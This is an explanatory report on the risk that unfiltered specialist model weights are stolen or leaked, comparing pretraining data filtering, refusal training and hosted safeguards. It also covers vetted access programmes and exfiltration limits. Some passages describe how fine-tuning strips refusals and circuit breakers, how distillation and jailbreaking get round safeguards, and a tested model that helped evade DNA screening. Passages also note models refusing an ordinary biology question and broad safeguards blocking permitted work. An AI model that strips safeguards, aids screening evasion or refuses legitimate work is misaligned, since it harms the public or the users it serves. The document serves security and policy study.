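# Theft and leakage risk of unfiltered specialist model weights

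## What an unfiltered specialist model is and what it means to lose its weights

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, and it gets most of its abilities from its training text. Some of that text is hazardous. For example, research on how viruses spread helps people make vaccines, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Some developers therefore use pretraining data filtering, which means removing hazardous documents before training so that the model never learns what they contain. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, already do some basic filtering.

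Biosecurity and security professionals may need the hazardous knowledge that a filter removes. A developer could therefore keep a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered specialist model for professionals whose identity, institution and purpose it has checked. The risk is that a thief who copies the specialist model's weights gets the knowledge the filter was meant to withhold. How bad that would be depends on what a copy of a model contains and which safeguards come with it.

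### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They start out random, and the developer adjusts them during pretraining by running an enormous body of text through the model. At each token (a word or part of a word), the training software compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, then changes the weights slightly to make the actual one more likely. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts and a good deal of laboratory technique. Knowledge of a subject such as virology is spread across the weights rather than stored in any one of them, which helps explain why Rathi and Radford consider it extremely hard to remove a capability once a model has it.

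Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a much smaller body of text, chosen to adjust a finished model. A developer fine-tunes a model to answer questions helpfully or to decline dangerous ones. Anyone else who holds the weights can fine-tune it too, for their own purposes. Fine-tuning takes far fewer resources than pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained small research models on 550 billion tokens, and the heaviest fine-tuning attack they tried used about 300 million, less than a thousandth as many. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights can skip pretraining and go straight to fine-tuning.

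The weights are stored in one or more ordinary computer files. Each of those research models has 6.9 billion weights, which at two bytes apiece take up about 14 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick. Frontier models are far larger, but they can be copied in the same way. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without a password or a connection to the developer. After many data breaches, the victim can make the stolen data worthless by changing a password or key, but a developer has no such way to disable stolen weights. Even if it deletes its own file or trains a better model, the copy still works. In a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues makes this point about openly released weights, saying that nobody can roll back every copy once the public has downloaded a model. A stolen file starts with one holder instead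 of thousands, so it may never spread, depending on what the thief does with it.

### Three meanings of "unfiltered"

People call a model unfiltered for different reasons. Its developer may have left hazardous documents in the training data. The developer may have trained it not to refuse, or skipped the training that teaches refusal. Or the developer may have switched off its hosted safeguards, chiefly the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers on the developer's servers. These differences matter a great deal once the weights are stolen or leaked, though a customer might not notice them, since each of these models will answer questions that the ordinary version declines.

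If a data filter keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights, a stolen copy lacks that knowledge too. The thief can try to put it back by fine-tuning on hazardous papers, and the work this takes is a fair measure of how well the filter protects the model. Rathi and Radford measured this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They compared filtering with unlearning, a family of methods that remove knowledge from a model after pretraining, and counted how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model level with an unfiltered one. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the attacker needed 13 times as much text when individual medical tokens had been removed before training as when unlearning had been used. Removing whole documents, the cruder and more common way to filter, required only 1.5 times as much text as unlearning. In *DETER*, Glarou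 and Jaggi (2026) also say that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning and that filtering is more resistant.

Resistance has limits, though. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, expect partial recovery even from filtered models if the attacker has substantially more data or computing power than their tests allowed. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use hazardous documents that someone pastes into the question.

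Refusal training fares much worse. The thief receives it with the weights, but it changes only what the model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Researchers have tried to build versions that withstand tampering, but O'Brien and colleagues, reviewing that work, conclude that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo them. A thief may not need to develop the technique, because people already use Hugging Face, a public site for exchanging models, to share open models with the refusals removed, according to The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers. Developers also make such versions for their own use. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) had a "helpful-only" version of the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write examples of hazardous text to test their filters for *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining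 Data Filtering*.

A copy of a model's weights does not include the safeguards that run on the developer's servers. Anthropic describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its public model of June 2026, as separate AI systems that detect risky requests, which a weaker model then answers. Someone who copies the main model's weights has no reason to rebuild those systems, and the developer cannot log use or ban accounts on a machine it does not own. *Protein Set Transformer* records that the web server for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, blocks certain viral proteins, whereas the developers of Evo, a model of DNA, left viruses with eukaryotic hosts (animals, plants and fungi among them) out of its training data. Running AlphaFold 3 from its weights avoids the server's block, but a copy of Evo still has the gap in its knowledge.

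A specialist model adds a new target for theft only if its weights hold something that the public model's weights lack. Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 doesn't add one. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

### Why a developer might keep two models

Roland and colleagues describe a dilemma for a developer that serves all users with a single model. If the model has a dual-use capability, meaning one with both beneficial and harmful applications, it poses a misuse risk wherever it is deployed, but withholding it denies everyone the benefits. Security engineers have long had a rule for such cases called least privilege, under which each user gets only the permissions that the task requires. Applied to AI, this would mean training separate models with different capabilities for different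 users, which Roland and colleagues call the gold standard of access control.

Filtering makes some defensive work harder, and a clear example is judging early whether a new variant of a known virus is dangerous. ESM is a family of protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as a chatbot's model learns from sentences. BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an early ESM model on the spike proteins of the COVID virus, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them, according to *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's announcement of a later model in the family.

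That later model has a filtered version, ESM3-open, whose weights EvolutionaryScale released to the public. Its training data left out 10.6 million sequences that matched viral proteins or proteins of organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), the technical paper on ESM3, reports tests against 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations change what a protein does. ESM3-open did about as well as its predecessor on non-viral proteins, but on viral proteins it did substantially worse than EVMutation, an older statistical method. EvolutionaryScale also trained a matching model without the filter, and the comparison leaves little doubt that the filter caused the drop. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Evo 2, the successor to Evo, also made weaker predictions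 about human viruses after its developers trained it without viruses that can infect human cells.

Neither model would work well for a public health team tracking variants. The evidence is less direct for a chat assistant, but the overlap between hazardous and useful knowledge is easy to see. One question in the test that O'Brien and colleagues used to check their filter is which mutations recur when H5N1 bird flu spreads through the air between mammals. A veterinary laboratory examining samples from an infected farm would want a model that can answer it.

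Most biologists may not need the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on ordinary chemistry and biology questions at the filtering threshold they chose, and Rathi and Radford saw only a slight loss in biology performance when they filtered out medicine. If these results carry over to frontier models, demand for the unfiltered model would come mainly from people who study dangerous pathogens directly.

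Cost weighs against a second model too. Roland and colleagues consider a separate training run for each group of users prohibitively expensive at frontier scale. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic because they think a developer could train the missing material back into the filtered model, which they judge reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an adversary. The developer's advantage presumably comes partly from already having the removed documents. Those documents are also sensitive, since a good filter gathers the most hazardous parts of the corpus in one place. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they removed, as a precaution.

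### Four kinds of loss

Reports that someone "got into" a restricted model can refer to very different events. Weight theft is copying the weights without permission, either by breaking into the developer's systems or as an insider. How hard that is depends on the developer's defences, which RAND, an American research institute, grades from SL1 to SL5. A partner leak happens through an outside organisation, such as a university or a government laboratory, that the developer had legitimately given access. How serious the leak is depends on whether the partner had the weights or only accounts on the developer's servers.

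Unauthorised use means querying a hosted model without permission and without obtaining its weights, for example with a stolen login. The intruder gets answers only while the login works, and the developer's safeguards still apply. A specialist model may have fewer of these safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that this life-sciences model, which is restricted to approved organisations, does not automatically block unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI relies on vetting, the model's refusals of weapons requests, and monitoring that can lead it to withdraw access. An intruder might therefore read many answers before anyone intervened.

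Distillation is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to do this to Claude, and warns that others could release the resulting models without appropriate safeguards. Distillation copies only what the outputs reveal. Even so, distilling an unfiltered specialist model could pass on significant knowledge, because a large collection of its answers on virology would be good training text for a model that had not been trained on the subject.

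| Kind of loss | What the taker ends up with | Can the developer revoke it? | Would the developer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | The whole model, without hosted safeguards and open to fine-tuning | No | Perhaps the copying; not the later use |
| Partner leak of weights | The same | No | Probably only if the partner notices and reports it |
| Partner leak of access | Answers, while the account works | Yes, except for answers already given | Quite possibly, from the logs |
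| Unauthorised use | Answers, while the login works | Yes, except for answers already given | Quite possibly, unless the use looks normal |
| Distillation | A separate model that imitates some abilities | Access, yes; the imitation, no | Often, because it takes a great many queries |

### Has anyone announced such a pair?

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have publicly presented a data-filtered public model together with a specialist model that keeps what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford propose this arrangement for closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, but only as something "we could imagine". The evidence about its risks therefore comes from closely related cases.

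Some of these models are experiments. Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, to measure the filter's effect. On four-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, so a thief would gain little by taking the unfiltered model instead of the filtered one. But these were medium-sized models, and a frontier pair could differ far more. Rathi and Radford found that the gap widens as models grow, in tests that went up to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues found the same in tests up to 5 billion.

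The related commercial models differ from this pattern in other ways. The two Claude models share one set of weights. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by further training its general model, GPT-5.5, on life-sciences data, and says it did not specifically train the new model on virology. ESM3 comes closest to the pattern. The weights of its filtered 1.4-billion-parameter version are public, while EvolutionaryScale offers other models in the family, with up to 98 billion parameters, through its own servers. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* describes the filtering as a precaution for the open model alone, which implies that the hosted models were trained with the viral data. But these are protein models, and EvolutionaryScale opened its servers through a public beta to scientists in academia and industry, a much wider group than vetted biosecurity specialists.

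A frontier lab could also hold both a filtered model and its unfiltered sibling without saying so. O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that the developers who mention filtering their pretraining data don't say precisely what they removed or how much. An outsider would therefore have trouble telling the unfiltered sibling from any other internal model.

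## The view that an unfiltered model undoes the protection of filtering

One objection to keeping an unfiltered specialist model is that a single theft undoes the filter. No single author appears to have set out this objection in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Filtering still protects a model after someone has taken its weights. Refusal training and hosted safeguards do not.
2. An unfiltered model has only those weaker protections, and a thief can get rid of them.
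3. One successful theft therefore gives the thief the knowledge that the filter kept out of the public model.
4. The developer cannot recall the copy, so the loss is permanent.
5. By describing a model as unfiltered, the developer tells attackers which file to take.

The evidence that filtering still protects after the weights are stolen or leaked comes mainly from O'Brien and colleagues. In a blog post on the same work, they add that merely suppressing knowledge is plausible only where users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors. The point about permanence extends what Bengio and colleagues say about openly released weights. The rest, including the application to a specialist model, is inference.

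### The Deep Ignorance experiment

To find out what a filter withholds, O'Brien and colleagues trained a family of 6.9-billion-weight models that differ only in their training data, so they could attribute any difference in results to the filter. They trained each model first on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with extra science.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each training document against a list of keywords that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on subjects close to bioweapons. Documents with at least two of the keywords go to the second stage, a small classifier that classifies the text as a whole, so a notice telling people to cover their coughs may mention pathogens and still pass. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

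The keywords flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training set, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million. The researchers' stronger filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier, including 9.36% of the documents in the final, science-heavy phase. Their weaker filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on a rival method, reports that the filter catches 98% of hazardous documents but that only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Much of what only the unfiltered model learned is therefore ordinary biology.

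The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about harmless techniques related to bioweapons. Models can often pick the right option without understanding the question, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three models answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The scores below come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's download page for the unfiltered model. Guessing would score 25% on either biology test.

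| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options scored separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Stronger filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, with knowledge suppressed after training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

A thief who took the unfiltered model instead of the strongly filtered one would get a model that scores about 8 points higher on multiple choice and 12 points higher in the second format, where the filtered model does no better than guessing. The two models hardly differ in general ability.

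The bottom row of the table helps explain why an unfiltered model can look safe while its developer still controls it. The researchers gave that model extra training called circuit breaking, which scrambles its internal signals when hazardous biology comes up. It scored as low as the filtered models or lower, but the knowledge was still in its weights. When the researchers fine-tuned circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly failed, whereas the filtered models' scores held steady. A thief could therefore remove this protection by accident while adapting the model to an unrelated task.

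The researchers also attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 bioweapons-related documents for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. However, tampering directly with the filtered models' internal signals worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, though not in the second format, and no defence held against fine-tuning combined with hazardous documents in the prompt.

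O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not many. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good text to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suggest that an attacker's own collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. An unfiltered copy would save the thief that money and trouble. This benefit is real but smaller than the phrase "undoes the filter" implies, at least for a thief who could afford to collect the text.

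EleutherAI published the unfiltered model so that other researchers could compare it with the filtered ones, and anyone can download it. The release seems to pose little danger, because the model does not follow instructions, often repeats itself, and gets fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions right. The researchers stopped training once their baseline reached 50% on the original version of the test, to save the rest of their computing budget for filters. The experiment is good evidence that filtering creates a gap between the models that fine-tuning does not easily close, but weak evidence of how wide the gap would be in a frontier model or whether the difference would help anyone in a laboratory.

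### Anthropic's study and later tests

At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues filtered out material on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. The 2.9-point drop they measured was a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, which was only 8.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter removed 42% of that advantage in their own model on multiple choice. The two tests covered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

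Chen and colleagues had trouble deciding what to remove. They tried six kinds of classifier, and the most accurate on artificial test documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They settled on a much smaller classifier that they had fine-tuned. An unfiltered model can give a thief only what the filter removed from the public one. They measured that gap but left it to future work to find out how much of it an attacker could close by fine-tuning the public model.

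Rathi and Radford measured how the gap widens as models grow by comparing how much computing power an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered one on medical text. At the largest size they tried, the unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth as much when whole documents had been removed from the filtered model's training data, and less than a seven-thousandth when individual tokens had been removed. The token-filtered model's written answers to health questions also scored ten times worse for correctness. If the gap keeps widening up to frontier scale, a thief would gain much more than the 8 to 12 points in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The trend may not continue, because a far more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the general science it learned, and tests on small models would not reveal that. Models of proteins and DNA may also behave differently,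 and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats them as a case that needs its own tests.

Researchers are also finding ways to make filtered models more resistant to retraining on the removed knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi trained models on filtered text while pushing medical knowledge out of them. For a model with one billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi do not draw this conclusion, but if a developer keeps both a public filtered model and an unfiltered one, making the public model less useful to someone who wants hazardous knowledge makes the unfiltered one more worth stealing.

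Nobody appears to have published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models at the scale of today's leading systems. The nearest case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits, meaning code that attacks a software flaw, and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of an earlier one, Kimi K3. Moonshot therefore presumably made the reduction after pretraining, so the case provides little evidence of how well a pretraining filter works at that size.

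### How much one theft would undo

Filtering a hosted public model limits what users can get by jailbreaking it, which means wording a request so that it gets past the safeguards. It also limits what a thief can get from the model's weights. Stealing the specialist model does not change what users can get from the public model, which still lacks virology knowledge and gives poor answers even when jailbroken. The filter would become pointless only if the stolen model reached the people the filter was meant to stop.

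Whether it reaches them depends on who steals it. An intelligence agency might keep the file to itself, which would give the knowledge to one more organisation, quite possibly one that already employs virologists. A criminal or an activist might post it online, but even then, not everyone could use it easily. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, about 400 times the size of the models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Running a model that large takes a cluster of specialised chips. People can rent those, so the model's size would slow its spread but not prevent it. A smaller specialist model would spread much more easily.

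The claim about permanence is true of the file, but the thief's advantage may not last as long. O'Brien and colleagues note that openly released models tend to trail closed ones by six to twelve months, so a stolen general model would lose most of its advantage fairly soon. A stolen unfiltered model might keep its advantage in virology for much longer if developers of open models also adopt filters. Wide use of filtering would then make a theft more damaging, because fewer other sources would offer the same help.

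### Whether the specialist model is a new target

If a developer already has unfiltered general models, a thief can get the hazardous knowledge from those, and the specialist model only adds another copy of it. Such models are probably common. A developer that began filtering only recently still has its older weights, unless it has deleted them. A developer that tests its filter as carefully as Chen and colleagues did will have trained an unfiltered model for comparison. EvolutionaryScale's hosted protein models are probably another example.

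Developers also hold many variants that refuse less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude Gov, a version for national-security work that declines fewer requests and runs on Amazon's cloud services for classified material. It also lists internal models for narrow jobs such as producing training data. Claude Gov's distinctive behaviour comes from training after pretraining, so a thief should gain little more from it than from the ordinary Claude model it is built on.

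A thief with one chance might ignore all of these and steal the developer's most capable model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) discusses a model that Anthropic calls Model 2 and uses only internally. Anthropic rates it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Mowshowitz thinks its theft would be "extremely bad". If its training data included the hazardous documents, a specialist model would offer the thief little more.

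A specialist model does create a new target for theft if the developer filters every new general model. The developer's remaining unfiltered models fall further behind the frontier each year, and it can delete them. But it has to keep the specialist model up to date, because vetted users will not want an outdated one, so there would always be a current unfiltered model to steal. Even without a specialist model, a thief could steal the filtered weights along with the documents that the filter removed, if the developer kept them, and try to train the knowledge back in.

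A label could also help the thief. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its network, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own report of that month. Under such a limit, copying out several terabytes is slow and easy to notice, and a thief who can do it only once needs to know which file to take. Without a label, the thief would have to copy several models or find a way to test them in place. The developer could give the file a dull name and not discuss its training publicly, but this would mainly hinder outsiders with no source inside the company, because vetted users would have to know that the model exists and many employees would know where it is.

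### How closing other routes could encourage theft

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises an argument about incentives from its appendix on protecting weights. Someone who wants a capable model without its safeguards has alternatives to stealing the weights. They could pose as a legitimate customer, exploit terms under which Anthropic keeps no record of their queries, or distil the model from its answers. Anthropic is making each of these harder with stricter customer checks, limits on no-record accounts and defences against distillation, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

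Anthropic makes this argument about its weights in general. Applying it to a specialist model is an inference, though a natural one, because jailbreaking the public model yields little hazardous knowledge once that model is filtered. Anyone who wants that knowledge from the developer then has to get through vetting, misuse a vetted user's account or steal the unfiltered weights. This change would matter most for hostile states, which Anthropic does not claim to be able to keep out.

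However, the people losing their old routes may not want hazardous biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic has traced distillation campaigns to seven laboratories based in China, all of which targeted its generally available models rather than Mythos. The company MiniMax ran one of the largest known campaigns, collecting over 13 million exchanges on coding and software tool use, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. When Anthropic released a newer model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Companies like this are after general ability, so if they turned to theft, the weights of the best general model would suit them better than those of a virology specialist.

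Theft also differs from distillation, which requires no break-in, as LawAI points out in a commentary. A company that gave up on distillation would need intruders or a corrupt insider to get the weights, and would presumably run a much greater legal risk. Some companies would give up or settle for an open model.

For biology, the older routes may not have become much harder yet. Anthropic's defences against distillation condense the main model's reasoning before users see it and use a smaller model to paraphrase much of the text the main model writes between actions. Anthropic tested these defences by fine-tuning other models on the altered output. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the defences clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

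## The view that one guarded unfiltered model is worth the risk

A supporter of the specialist model can accept that a theft could not be undone and still want to keep the model. Defenders need some of what the filter removes, and far fewer people can steal the weights or pass the vetting than can jailbreak an unfiltered public model. The specialist model would also have few users, so the developer could protect it with measures too slow or expensive for a service with millions of customers.

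OpenAI argues the point about defenders on behalf of its own restricted model. The point about security is mostly inference.

### What defenders would use it for

In May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that gives selected organisations access to GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life-sciences model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that as AI grows more powerful in biology, the institutions that prevent and respond to biological threats need equally powerful tools.

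Among the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity has the clearest need for hazardous knowledge. It builds software that screens orders for custom DNA, judging each sequence by its function so that it can catch new designs. A model that had never learned what makes a virus dangerous would presumably be poor at this. The same knowledge can also help someone evade screening. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, measured how well OpenAI's public flagship could get around commercial screening software, and a version without biological safeguards scored 69.8% (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). A screening company would want to find gaps in its software before anyone else does.

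Other uses on OpenAI's list depend less on hazardous material. Epidemiological modelling draws mostly on statistics, and a filtered model might do it well. Vaccine work falls in between. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is using GPT-Rosalind to speed up vaccine development, including against an Ebola strain that had no licensed vaccine. The need for an unfiltered model is therefore real, but it covers fewer tasks than the word "biodefence" suggests.

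Filtering might also let the developer loosen its other safeguards. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher reports asking several models about a method for removing human DNA from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. An expert colleague scored the best answers from the two open-weight models at 85% and Opus 5 at 75%.

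This was one question, and hosted safeguards blocked the answer rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. But safeguards tend to be broad when a model has a lot of knowledge. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and acknowledged that this was stricter than it would like. If a filter had removed the dangerous material, the developer could let the public model answer more of these questions. Only people whose work requires the removed material would then have to apply for the specialist model.

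Even researchers who need a specialist model may not need it to include all the hazardous material. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of when models refuse. The test separates a narrow group of highest-risk topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, from risky dual-use topics that it thinks verified researchers should be able to ask about. A specialist model built on those lines would cover the dual-use topics and could leave out the highest-risk ones.

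### How GPT-Rosalind admits its users

GPT-Rosalind is the closest working example of a biology model for vetted users. OpenAI offered it first to companies in the United States, and early customers included Amgen and Moderna (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, April 16, 2026). Customers use it through ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex or an API, so they do not need a copy of the weights.

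OpenAI trained the 5.5 version, released in June, not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, except weapons requests, and made vetted access the primary safeguard. An applicant must have a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use for the model, suitable governance and the ability to control who uses the model. OpenAI also runs business verification and compliance checks on applicants outside government. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work such as biodefence and preparing for epidemics.

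In *Request access*, the application form for the early version, OpenAI asked for controls against insiders, a process for reporting misconduct and a named person responsible for safety. The person who submitted the form had to pass a government ID check. After approval, the customer decides which of its staff may use the model, and OpenAI requires it to admit only those with a legitimate need. Because OpenAI relies on customers to vet their own scientists, a careless customer could let in someone OpenAI would have turned away. OpenAI would then have to catch any misuse through its monitoring.

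Rosalind Biodefense has two tracks under this system. The first is for outside developers who build defensive tools. OpenAI pays for their access and provides launch support, and qualified teams anywhere in the world can apply. The second is for US government bodies and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for example, is studying how the model could help its scientists identify promising medical countermeasures.

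Access to GPT-Rosalind has widened quickly. OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September and in October added a plan for university laboratories, which OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* describes as sponsored access. This weakens the argument that a specialist service would be small and therefore easier to guard. A developer with a useful product and a waiting list will find it hard to keep the service small. More customers do not necessarily mean more copies of the weights, but they do give a thief more logins to steal and more traffic to hide in.

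Vetted access may also get less scrutiny than public release. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that developers have mostly evaluated ordinary public deployment, although trusted-access programmes can materially change a model's biological risk.

GPT-Rosalind is better evidence about vetting than about theft. OpenAI built it on GPT-5.5, but it did worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. A thief interested mainly in virology would have had little reason to steal it rather than GPT-5.5.

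### One set of weights for Fable and Mythos

Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, so Anthropic separates their users through hosted safeguards alone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists and security teams apply for Mythos 5.2, the current version of the restricted model, through separate verification programmes. Anthropic can also lift safeguards selectively. In June it planned to give some biologists a version of Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

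Using one guarded unfiltered model for both public and restricted access is cheaper and more flexible than training a second model. It also means that every server running the public model holds whatever hazardous knowledge the restricted model has.

The amount of hazardous knowledge in a model's weights depends partly on its training data, and Anthropic and OpenAI disclose little about theirs. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean removing documents about weapons, or just removing spam. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 doesn't mention filtering out hazardous material, although OpenAI could have filtered the data for the underlying GPT-5.5.

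Test results are more informative, and they suggest that neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Mythos 5 was built with a filter that removed virology in general. SecureBio tested Astra with its biological classifiers switched off, but with the same underlying model as the versions with full safeguards. It scored about 61% on difficult questions about virology laboratory work, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for that task. A narrow filter could still have removed some weapons material without affecting these abilities.

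SecureBio's tests also exposed a weakness in relying on safeguards added to a knowledgeable model. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request for help in evading DNA screening, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%, apparently without anyone intending the change. OpenAI supplied a corrected version after SecureBio reported the problem, and the full production safeguards blocked all such requests throughout. A gap in the training data should be more dependable than trained refusals, provided the developer applies the filter to each new model.

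### Fewer copies to guard

Whether a specialist model adds risk depends on the alternative. The objection that one theft undoes the filter is based on a comparison with having no unfiltered model at all. If today's public models already contain the hazardous knowledge, as the test results suggest, a developer that filtered its public model and kept one guarded specialist would hold that knowledge in fewer places than it does now.

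A popular model runs on many servers, and each group of machines that serves it needs a copy of the weights. Anthropic also offers its models through other companies' platforms, which probably puts copies on hardware it does not own. If all these machines ran filtered weights, a thief who broke into one would not get the removed knowledge. The developer could then concentrate its most expensive protections on the few machines that run the specialist model.

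A small service can also use protections that a large one cannot, such as a tight limit on how much data leaves its servers. If 1,000 vetted scientists each received 100,000 words a day, at six bytes a word, the service would send out about 600 megabytes a day. If the developer capped outgoing data at that amount, a thief who used the entire allowance would need about 25 years to copy a model the size of Kimi K3, which is 5.6 terabytes. A public service with 100 million users who each received 1,000 words a day would have to send out about 600 gigabytes a day, enough to copy the same model in just over nine days.

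These usage figures are invented, and a thief could compress the weights to get them out sooner. The cap also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. But the gap is large enough that it would remain under quite different assumptions, and it supports the claim that a small service is easier to protect.

The number of targets falls only if the developer also filters every new general model and either deletes its older unfiltered models or puts them under the same protections. That is a much bigger commitment than launching a specialist product.

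### A rough formula for what theft would cost

A little arithmetic helps to show how much of the filter's benefit would survive. Let q be the chance that someone steals the specialist model during the period in which its knowledge matters. Let r be the share of would-be misusers whom the stolen copy reaches. If there is no theft, the filter keeps all its protection. If there is one, the filter still protects against everyone the copy does not reach, which is a share of 1 − r. Weighting these two outcomes by their chances gives (1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − r), which simplifies to:

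share of the filter's protection kept = 1 − q × r

Suppose q is 0.3. If the thief keeps the copy secret and it reaches a tenth of would-be misusers, the filter keeps 97% of its protection on average. If the thief publishes the weights and everyone can use them, the filter keeps 70%. The table adds other values, all illustrative.

| Chance of theft (q) | Copy kept secret (r = 0.1) | Copy reaches half (r = 0.5) | Open publication (r = 1) |
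|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 70% | 40% |

The period matters a good deal when choosing q. A 10% chance of theft each year adds up to about 27% over three years.

The risk depends as much on what the thief does with the file as on whether the theft happens. An intelligence service has reasons to keep the model secret, because publishing it would alert the developer and give the model to the service's rivals. An activist or a disgruntled employee might want publicity, and a criminal might sell copies to several buyers. A company could train its own product on the stolen model's answers and then release that product's weights, which would spread some of the knowledge without the original file appearing in public.

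Rare publishers can therefore account for most of the expected loss. Suppose the 30% chance of theft is made up of a 25% chance of a thief who hoards and a 5% chance of one who publishes. The expected loss is 0.25 × 0.1 from the hoarder plus 0.05 × 1 from the publisher, or 7.5%. In this example, publishers commit a sixth of the thefts but cause two-thirds of the loss. Better security may help more than the fall in q alone suggests, because it should stop amateurs and criminals before it stops states, and states seem more likely to hoard. Insiders are an exception, because they could get around strong defences and might want to publish.

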